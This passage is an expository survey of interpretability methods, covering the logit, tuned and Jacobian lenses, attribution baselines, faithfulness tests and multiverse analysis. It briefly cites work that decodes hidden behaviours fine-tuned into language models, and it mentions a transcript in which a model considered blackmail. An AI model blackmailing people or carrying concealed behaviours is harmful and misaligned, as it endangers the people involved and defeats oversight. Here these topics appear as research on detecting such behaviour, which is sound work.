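Belrose and colleagues had good reason to want a replacement for the logit lens. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, they found that the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from that of the model's final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average final-layer distributions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

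The lens did worse on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a few coordinates that have very high variance in some layers but not others. Even without those coordinates, the statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are farther apart, so an output step built for the last layer may decode an earlier one incorrectly.

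The tuned lens had a much smaller bias and predicted the next token better in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the model. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens relied on at least some features that the model also uses.

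In most of this evidence, a lens is judged by how well it matches the final output. That is the right standard for finding out what the model would predict if it stopped early, but not for finding "Mars", because it counts a lens that shows "Mars" as wrong. The BLOOM result is a more serious problem, because a lens that repeats the input for half the network is of little use for either purpose.

### Testing the lenses on known intermediate steps

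Gurnee and colleagues instead tested whether each lens could recover a concept that the model must compute on the way to its answer. They wrote six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and typing errors. For each prompt, the concept was a single-token word that appeared in neither the input nor the expected output. A lens counted as recovering the concept if the word was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined the results for many values of $k$.

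They also tested whether the directions each lens assigned to these words affected the answer. In one test, they removed a concept's direction from the stream and measured how much the output changed. In the other, they replaced it with a different concept's direction. Replacing "Mars" with "Neptune", for instance, should change the answer from "red" to "blue".

| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
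|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the concept | Second | Worst | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of removing the concept, on multi-step facts | About half as large | About half as large | Largest |
| Changing the answer by swapping concepts | Less often | Less often | Most often, in all three sizes of model |
| Predicting the model's output | Between the other two at most layers | Best at every layer | Worst at most layers |

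The Jacobian lens was modestly better than the logit lens on multi-step facts and associations, but much better on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the residual stream at a position where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so training the lens to predict the next token did little to make it show anything else.

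In one example, a question had "red" as its answer and Mars as an intermediate step. From earlier to later layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the way through, then "Mars", then "red".

The recovery test favours lenses that don't predict the output, because the researchers chose concepts that differ from it. Counting a success at any layer also helps a lens whose top tokens change from layer to layer, because it has more chances to match the concept. The removal test has a similar problem, since the Jacobian lens already selects directions by their effect on the output. The swap test is stronger evidence because the answer has to change to the one the new concept implies, and the Jacobian lens isn't fitted to produce that change.

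Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful and say it captures much of the same content in the later layers. It also needs no fitting, so it is a sensible first choice for those layers. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the model's next token, so we can't use their agreement there to judge which is better.

### Settings of the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens has more settings than its formula suggests. Gurnee and colleagues tested the following on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

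| Setting | Their default | Alternatives | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Last but one | Last | Including the last layer sometimes added noise |
| Gradients through attention patterns | Included | Left out, so that each head's attention stays fixed | Leaving them out could increase the causal effect |
| Later positions | The current token and all later ones | Only the current token, or only later ones | Fairly consistent results |
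| Averaging | Mean | Median, or a mean without outliers | The mean was slightly better at recovering concepts |
| Text | Similar to pretraining data | Narrower text, or some positions left out | No meaningful improvement |
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | As few as 1 | 10 already beat both other lenses |

These tests averaged scores over many prompts. Two versions of the lens can have the same average score but give different top tokens for the same activation, so an analyst with a finding from a single prompt should refit the lens and read that prompt again. Refitting takes little compute, since 10 prompts are often enough.

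Outside reviewers who saw an advance draft built the lens for another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the experiments. They interpreted the results on later positions differently. The version that counted only the current token recovered concepts only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the Jacobian lens's advantage in that test seems to come from including later tokens. This makes sense for a concept like "Mars", which a model may use or mention well after first computing it. The reviewers expected some false positives and recommended using the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

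Published code can add its own settings. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. For prompts of equal length, the sum is a constant multiple of the average over all pairs of positions, and the normalisation step removes the constant. But the formula above also permits averaging within each starting position first and then across starting positions, which gives more weight to positions late in the prompt.

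How an analyst combines layers can also affect which lens looks better. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned language models to have hidden behaviours. They then decoded the main directions in which the weights had changed with each lens, and checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

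A refinement called the J++-lens did improve the combined rank in all 12 settings. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and adds the results with a weight for each cluster:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

Its developers chose the weights so that the lens would show the right intermediate step on a set of labelled tasks. The improvement therefore also requires the analyst to choose a set of tasks whose intermediate steps they claim to know.

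### A target layer that hid the content

In a looped transformer, changing the target layer changed where meaningful content seemed to appear. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times in a row. They first fitted a lens to the end of the fourth loop, as one would for an ordinary transformer. It gave only punctuation in the first three loops, which would suggest that meaningful content appears only at the end. They then fitted lenses to the end of each loop, which showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards.

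Wang and Reid explain this by the way Ouro was trained. Every loop has to end in a state that the output step can decode, so the model converts its results into that form and then converts them back at the start of the next loop. An average slope doesn't survive this conversion. They tracked "Italy" through a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot:

| Where the lens carried the activation | Similarity to the real target state | Did "Italy" survive? |
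|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | 0.19 | Yes |
| Within one loop of Ouro | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| From Ouro's second loop to its third | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The case that failed had a higher overall similarity than the first one that worked, so an analyst can't judge a lens by how well it reconstructs the whole state. Testing the lens on a concept that the state is known to contain is more informative.

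Some of Wang and Reid's results also depended on the readout. Two findings from a list of the top eight tokens disappeared when they measured the concepts with a more careful decomposition. In one experiment, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did. Both problems arose after they had fitted the lens.

### The model behind the lens and its vocabulary

A lens fitted on one model may not suit a fine-tuned version of it. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies AI agents that give in to a majority, compares the logit and Jacobian lenses on the same activations. The available Jacobian lens for one of its models, Gemma, had been fitted on the model before instruction tuning, so the researchers fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model using 100 Wikipedia passages. They kept the old lens as a secondary readout.

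This may matter little for some lenses. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on general web text it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. However, they again measured only how well the lens matched the final output, so the intermediate concepts could have changed without affecting the result.

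Every lens is also limited to the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If the lens shows only "photo", the reader can't tell which longer word it belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem when the Jacobian lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext" for a transcript in which the model was considering blackmail.

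To get around this, they built a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. They collected passages that led up to a word without using it, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and subtracted the average for the other words. After a further adjustment for how activations normally vary, this "template lens" produced "blackmail" directly. They warn that it has some of the tuned lens's faults, which is unsurprising, since it also learns from what tends to come next.

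### Do multilingual models work in English?

The choice of lens matters most in a dispute about multilingual models. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2 uses English as an intermediate step when it answers in another language. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

One study gave Llama-2 tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of the Chinese word and of "flower". The chosen words were single tokens in both languages, so both probabilities could be read directly. In the first half of the network, neither word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's overtook it near the end, with a jump in the last five layers. The pattern was the same for all three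 sizes of Llama-2, and for a task where the model filled in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. Training would make the lens turn an English-like state into the final Chinese word. In the Mars example, the tuned lens showed the output and hid the step before it, which supports this reasoning.

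The logit lens could have the opposite fault. It puts too much probability on some tokens, and if those are mostly English, English will look more prominent than it is. But a general preference for English would raise the probability of thousands of English words, not "flower" in particular, so the rise of the correct word is good evidence that the middle layers contain the meaning. It is weaker evidence that they favour the English form over the Chinese one, because that comparison depends on how the lens treats the two languages.

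Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, which is a milder conclusion than "the model translates into English".

Later studies extended the question to other models. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) included models with more training in languages other than English, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) looked at tasks in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Both used the logit lens or a closely related method. Repeating a readout on more models can show how widely a pattern holds, but not whether the lens produces it.

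Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested this by reading the same activations with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a statistical model. The statistical model learns where each language's activations usually lie and matches a new activation to the closest language. For exam questions in many languages, they used the two lenses to generate a few words from each intermediate layer, then used a classifier to identify the language of those words.

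The logit lens showed more English than the other two methods, which favoured the languages of the task. The gap between the logit lens and the statistical model was widest for moderately multilingual language models such as Llama 3.1. Between 50% and 75% of the way through these language models, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the statistical model already favoured the language of the question. An analyst could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which language dominates in those layers by changing only the method.

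Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens partly replaces the intermediate language with the final one, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. That can't explain the statistical model's result, because that model wasn't trained to match the output. But the statistical model may have its own bias. An activation from a Turkish question may resemble other Turkish activations because of the alphabet or the way the text splits into tokens, regardless of which language its meaning is closest to.

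The training data also mattered. In translation between languages other than English, English remained a strong competitor in Llama-2, but was weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The Llama-2 finding therefore does not necessarily generalize to every multilingual model, even if the logit lens is reliable.

Patching offers a check that doesn't need a lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares patching with the logit lens on the same prompts. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, a form of written Norwegian, the logit lens gave English function words a probability that rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. The patching results mostly supported the same conclusion, that the model first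 moves towards English and the Latin alphabet and later turns to the target language.

The Jacobian lens also agrees with the logit lens in one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples. On a multilingual prompt, both gave "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the answer in the other language. The tuned lens gave the answer from early on, with "big" lower in its ranking at some layers. This fits the view that the tuned lens hides an English stage, though the evidence is a single prompt on one model.

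On balance, the evidence supports an English-leaning stage in models trained mostly on English, because patching gave a similar result without decoding any activations. But estimates of how English the middle layers are change with the method, so the evidence doesn't support a specific number.

### A comparison that changed little with the lens

Switching lenses had little effect in a study of whether one language model can stand in for another. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same true-or-false questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and used the logit lens to record, at every layer, how much the score for "true" changed relative to "false". They measured how closely these changes matched across models.

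The squared correlation was below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the network, rose sharply between 55% and 70%, and reached about 0.40 at the output. Chlenski and colleagues repeated the analysis with tuned lenses, which they trained on separate questions from the same dataset, and saw no sign that this significantly affected their results. They describe this check as exploratory because it used one random seed, only some of the layers and a different training budget for each model.

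The effect is probably small because they measured changes in scores. In the earlier two-token example, the logit lens put token 1 ahead by 1 for the first state and by 1.5 for the second, while the tuned lens put it behind by 2 and then by 1.5. The lenses disagree about the top token, but both show token 1 gaining 0.5 between the states. Subtracting one readout from another at the same layer cancels the bias, apart from its effect on normalisation, so only the matrix $A_\ell$ can make much difference. The logit lens is therefore safer for measuring how deleting a sentence shifts the scores than for naming the top token.

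## Testing whether one setting is better than another

When two baselines or two ablations lead to different conclusions, one way to choose between them is to score both. For attribution to inputs, researchers mostly use a deletion test, which removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and measures how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order. Both tests must replace removed features with some value, so each has a baseline of its own.

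### The baseline inside the test

For $f = 2a + b$ at (1, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gave shares of 2 and 3, which ranks $b$ first. The baseline (0, 2) gave shares of 2 and 1, which ranks $a$ first. A deletion test compares the drops from removing $b$ and removing $a$:

| Values put in place of removed features | Drop from removing $b$ | Drop from removing $a$ | Winning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | (0, 0) |
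| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) |

Each baseline scores best when the test replaces removed features with that baseline's own values. This always happens in a linear model, because removing a feature lowers the output by exactly the feature's attribution, measured relative to the fill-in value. The test repeats the attribution calculation, so it can't check the result. An insertion test has the same problem, since restoring a feature adds back the same amount. In real networks the test and the attribution overlap only partly, as with the noise baselines and noise fill-in that Goh and colleagues used.

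Tests can also disagree when they use the same fill-in. Suppose a film review contains the words "brilliant", "superb" and "fun". Either "brilliant" or "superb" is enough for a positive score of 0.8, and "fun" adds 0.2. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the analyst deletes the highlighted words, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop in score when the analyst keeps only the highlighted words, and a small drop is good.

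| Highlighted word | Drop when deleted | Drop when kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0 | 0.2 |
| "fun" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Comprehensiveness favours "fun", while sufficiency favours "brilliant". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common tests can disagree in this way. They argue that the tests check different claims, rather than measuring the same one more or less well. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on certain words, and sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to produce it.

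### The shape of the missing pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) studied reversals in image tests in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used integrated gradients and another gradient method, each alone and with three ways of combining maps from noisy copies of the image. They removed pixels, trained a new classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. For a good attribution method, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are.

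With removed pixels set to a fixed mean value, the order of removal reversed the ranking of the integrated-gradients variants:

| Fill-in | Pixels removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean | Most relevant | Plain, variance, mean square, average |
| Fixed mean | Least relevant | Average, plain, mean square, variance |
| Estimate from neighbours | Most relevant | Average, plain, mean square, variance |
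| Estimate from neighbours | Least relevant | Average, plain, mean square, variance |

Averaging the maps was the worst choice in one order and the best in the other. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01.

Rong and colleagues traced much of this to the shape of the gaps. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object but leaves a gap on the same side, so the new classifier can still answer correctly. The attribution then looks bad because accuracy hasn't fallen. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that saw only which pixels had been removed reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

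The paper's remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving those directly beside it twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. The correlation between the rankings from the two orders rose to 0.61. Training a new classifier also became largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping that step cut computing time by about 99%.

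This is good evidence that visible gaps caused much of the reversal. It is weaker evidence that the new ranking is right, because both orders use the same fill-in and its faults could affect both. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows one such fault. Blurring an attribution map or spreading out its highest values adds no information about the model, but both usually lowered accuracy under ROAD. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, lower accuracy counts as an improvement. An analyst who used ROAD to choose between settings could therefore pick the one with smoother maps.

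### Tuning the test to pick a winner

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) showed how someone could exploit these choices. It compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency (based on the gradient at the input) and Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). The deletion test had three settings, which were how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attributions first. Using only values common in the literature gave 18 combinations for each dataset. The paper then searched for the combination that most favoured one method over the other two.

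Lower scores are better in this table:

| Images and test settings | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, uniform noise | 25.19 | **20.23** | 23.94 |
| Digits, blurring | **19.31** | 22.96 | 24.87 |
| Chest X-rays, tuned for LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chest X-rays, tuned for saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chest X-rays, tuned for Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |
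| ImageNet, tuned for LRP | 128.02 | **123.93** | 131.97 |
| ImageNet, tuned for Kernel SHAP | 74.93 | **74.21** | 74.66 |

On the digits, replacing noise with blurring moved LRP from last place to first. On the chest X-rays, tuning could put any method first, although Kernel SHAP's best margin over saliency was only 0.40. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method the settings were chosen to favour, so some rankings survive deliberate tuning, but that experiment used only 100 images.

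Honest researchers face the same problem, because they usually pick one combination from earlier papers. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) also found that results on ImageNet varied with the fill-in, and it recommends testing with several. Doing so can show that the results depend on the fill-in, but not which fill-in's results to trust.

### Higher scores for the same explanation

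Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while leaving the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts unchanged. They used classifiers based on the language model BERT and highlighted the top 10% of tokens in each text. A text made only of highlighted tokens, or with those tokens missing, looks unlike a normal document. They trained a detector to recognise such texts and wrapped it around the classifier:

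1. If the text is complete, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual prediction.
2. If only the highlighted tokens remain, it returns the predicted class with 100% confidence.
3. If the highlighted tokens are missing, it gives that class 0% confidence.

On film reviews, this greatly increased comprehensiveness:

| Source of the highlighting | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
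| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlighting with the wrapper beat every real method without it. Sufficiency rose by an average of only 0.05, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted tokens. It rose by 0.20 on a set of yes-or-no questions, where there was more room to improve.

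Nobody would build this wrapper by accident, so the experiment doesn't suggest that published scores are this inflated. The scores also describe the wrapped model correctly, since deleting the highlighted tokens does change its output. But it is a mistake to infer how the model handles whole reviews from its behaviour on fragments. The same inference is risky for an ordinary classifier, because its training did little to prepare it for fragments.

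### Why no baseline can answer some questions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can't reliably answer certain questions whatever baseline the analyst picks. The questions are about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. The theorem has three conditions:

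- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The model could be any member of a large class, which must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

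An example with one input shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 3 and the baseline 0, so completeness makes the score $f(3) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | Output rises |
| $2x$ up to 2, then $6 - x$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | Output falls |
| $1.5x$ up to 2, then 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | No change |

All three models have the same score, so the score can't show what a small increase would do. For any other baseline outside the neighbourhood, bending the models somewhere else gives the same result. With more features, linearity lets the argument apply to one feature at a time.

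Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour. Its sensitivity is the lowest rate at which it detects the second kind, over all models that have it, and its specificity is the lowest rate at which it correctly accepts the first kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

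The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which gives correct results for sufficiently small changes. The score of 3 is still correct, because the output is 3 higher than at the baseline. The theorem also concerns the worst case over many models, so a particular trained network might be easier to interpret.

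Their experiments suggest that trained networks are often not much easier. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally worked better with every feature in the baseline set to its minimum than with a baseline of zeros, but an analyst would have had no way to know that in advance. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

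A test built for one stated question avoids the theorem by running the model on nearby inputs instead of relying on the attribution. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01, and the output never changes faster than the input. The analyst tries $n$ random values in that range and reports an effect if any of them moves the output by more than 0.01. This never raises a false alarm about a feature with no effect, and it detects a real one with probability at least

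$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n$$

Five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. That is still practical for many models, and the answer needs no baseline.

### Planted circuits and shared benchmarks

Another way to avoid circular tests is to build a model whose mechanism is known. The Tracr models described earlier are built this way, although their correct circuit still depended on the ablation that defined it. *MIB* includes four ordinary language models and one model trained to identify indirect objects using a known circuit. Researchers can score a method on that circuit by checking whether it ranks the true connections above the others, without ablating anything during scoring.

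On the ordinary models, *MIB* measures how closely circuits of many sizes reproduce the full model's logit difference. It always gives the parts outside the circuit their values from a paired prompt. The benchmark also varied the replacement used to find circuits with edge attribution patching:

| Test | Mean | Fitted constant | Paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
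| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The paired prompt scores best on all the ordinary models here but worst on the planted circuit. *MIB* expected it to do best on the ordinary models, partly because the evaluation used the same kind of replacement, just as a zero baseline does best on a deletion test that fills with zeros. The planted circuit is a fairer test of the replacement, but the differences there are small and come from a single model. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28 on it, below the 0.44 for random scores, even though the same method scored an excellent 0.02 on GPT-2 small, where lower is better. *MIB* suggests that the method was run on too few examples, and that effects measured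 one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing search methods once the analyst has fixed the question. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across its tasks. The analyst must still choose between a performance measure, which is higher for circuits that more strongly favour the right answer, and a measure of how closely the circuit matches the full model, including its mistakes. If a circuit has 1.5 times the model's logit difference, the excess raises its performance score but puts it 0.5 away from a perfect match.

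*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark that produced better searches. One team resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign, while another combined the scores from several methods. All the evaluations still used paired prompts, so the results show which searches work well for that kind of ablation but not whether an analyst should use that ablation.

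### Predictions that can fail

An explanation can also predict the result of an intervention that the analyst hasn't tried. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then working out where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the region. An account based only on the silencing would wrongly predict that the damage ends singing permanently.

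Part of *MIB* tests such predictions. Suppose a language model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and an analyst thinks they have found where it stores the carry. Copying that part of the activation from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. With the best-performing method, such predictions were right for Llama 3.1 8B in 65% of cases at the best layer and 54% on average across layers. So either the proposed account of the carry is at best incomplete, or the method hasn't fully isolated the carry. The same method reached 99% at the best layer when used to find where Llama represents the answer to a multiple-choice question. The method uses training examples to learn which directions to copy, so its success also depends on the prompts used for training.

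Experiments can help choose between two settings only when the settings predict different results for the same intervention. In $f = 2a + b$, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) predict the effects of different interventions, setting $b$ to 0 and setting it to 2. Both predictions are correct, so testing them gives no reason to prefer either baseline. But for the earlier curve $1 - e^{-5x}$, multiplying the input by the gradient predicts the wrong result for setting the input to zero, so an experiment can rule it out.

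### Sorting the settings

An analyst can use this difference to decide which settings need a test at all:

1. State the question, including what the case is being compared with and what someone will do with the answer.
2. Work out which settings the question fixes. Don't change these because another value scores better on a benchmark.
3. Test the settings that only affect accuracy, such as the number of steps or samples, against an exact calculation or a more precise one.
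4. Keep every remaining setting open, and list the values that the question allows.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a case involving credit refusals. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, using one approved profile as the reference. Their illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

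The question is why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving the loan. A reference just above the pass mark suits this question, because the applicant needs to know where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an excellent customer. Official guidance gives this comparison as an example but also permits comparison with the average of all applicants. The question narrows the choice of reference but doesn't settle it, since an analyst could still use the average of applicants slightly above the pass mark or the nearest point on the approval boundary.

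The number of sampled orderings affects how accurate the estimated Shapley values are. Ten groups of inputs have only 1,024 subsets, so the lender can calculate the exact values and check whether sampling gives the same reasons.

How to treat joint effects remains undecided. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

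Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors triggers a penalty and an applicant has both, correcting only one has no effect, so neither would appear on the notice. The law doesn't specify how to divide joint effects, so the lender should apply both rules and check which applicants get different reasons.

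## Repeating the analysis under many defensible settings

The lender had one undecided setting with two values, so two runs covered every case. With several undecided settings, the analyst can run a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every sensible combination. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the method for psychology, where researchers usually report only one combination. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short et al., 2026), describes such choices as often defensible but rarely having a strong theoretical basis.

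### One survey, 120 data sets

Steegen et al. reanalysed a survey of 275 women about fertility and religiosity. The original researchers had found that single women were less religious in the fertile part of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). To get there, they had made five choices:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
- how to predict the next period (two)
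- who counts as single (three)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two)

Multiplying these gives 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 because their choices were inconsistent. For example, some excluded women based on the cycle length they reported but predicted their next period from a calculated length. Of the remaining 120 analyses, seven were significant at the 5% level. If fertility had no effect, chance alone would produce six on average.

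A multiverse can also show which choice matters most. In a second survey of 502 women, the result for social attitudes was significant in 49% of 210 analyses. It depended mostly on how the analysis classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". Counting them as single almost always gave a significant result, while counting them as in a relationship almost never did. A clearer question in the next survey would fix this. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, would not have revealed the problem, because it commits researchers to one combination of choices without showing the results of the others.

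A specification curve displays the same kind of analysis differently, sorting the results from lowest to highest and marking the settings behind each one underneath. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* lists a second difference, the use of inferential statistics. These test whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no effect.

### Turning runs into a count

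An attribution produces a list of scores or a circuit instead of a p-value, so the analyst also needs a rule for turning each result into a conclusion:

1. List the settings that the question leaves open, with values that other researchers have used.
2. Remove combinations that are inconsistent or that duplicate one another.
3. Write a fixed rule that assigns every possible result to one conclusion, such as "mainly early layers".
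4. Run every combination, apply the rule and count the conclusions.

The analyst should write the rule before seeing any results, since a vague rule leaves room to call two different circuits "broadly similar".

Two numbers summarise the count. Let $N$ be the number of specifications that produced a conclusion, and $n_c$ the number that produced conclusion $c$. The modal share is the fraction that gave the most common conclusion, and the flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different conclusions:

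$$\text{modal share} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten specifications split 6, 3 and 1 between early, late and middle layers. The modal share is 6/10 = 0.6. The flip rate is 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90, which is also 0.6. The match is a coincidence, as other splits with the same modal share show:

| Split of ten specifications | Modal share | Flip rate |
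|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The flip rate also depends on how many conclusions the rule allows. In a large multiverse with $k$ possible conclusions, it can't go much above $1 - 1/k$, so the maximum is about 50% for a rule with two conclusions and about 89% for a rule with nine.

To see how much one setting matters, the analyst can compare only specifications that share its value. Suppose the ten specifications used two outcome measures:

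| Outcome measure | Early | Late | Middle | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |

Each measure has 20 ordered pairs of specifications. All 20 agree for the logit difference and 6 agree for probability, so the flip rate with the measure held fixed is 1 − 26/40 = 0.35. This is the average of 0 for the logit difference and 0.7 for probability. A field that standardised on probability would see more disagreement than before.

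### 15,840 analyses of one task

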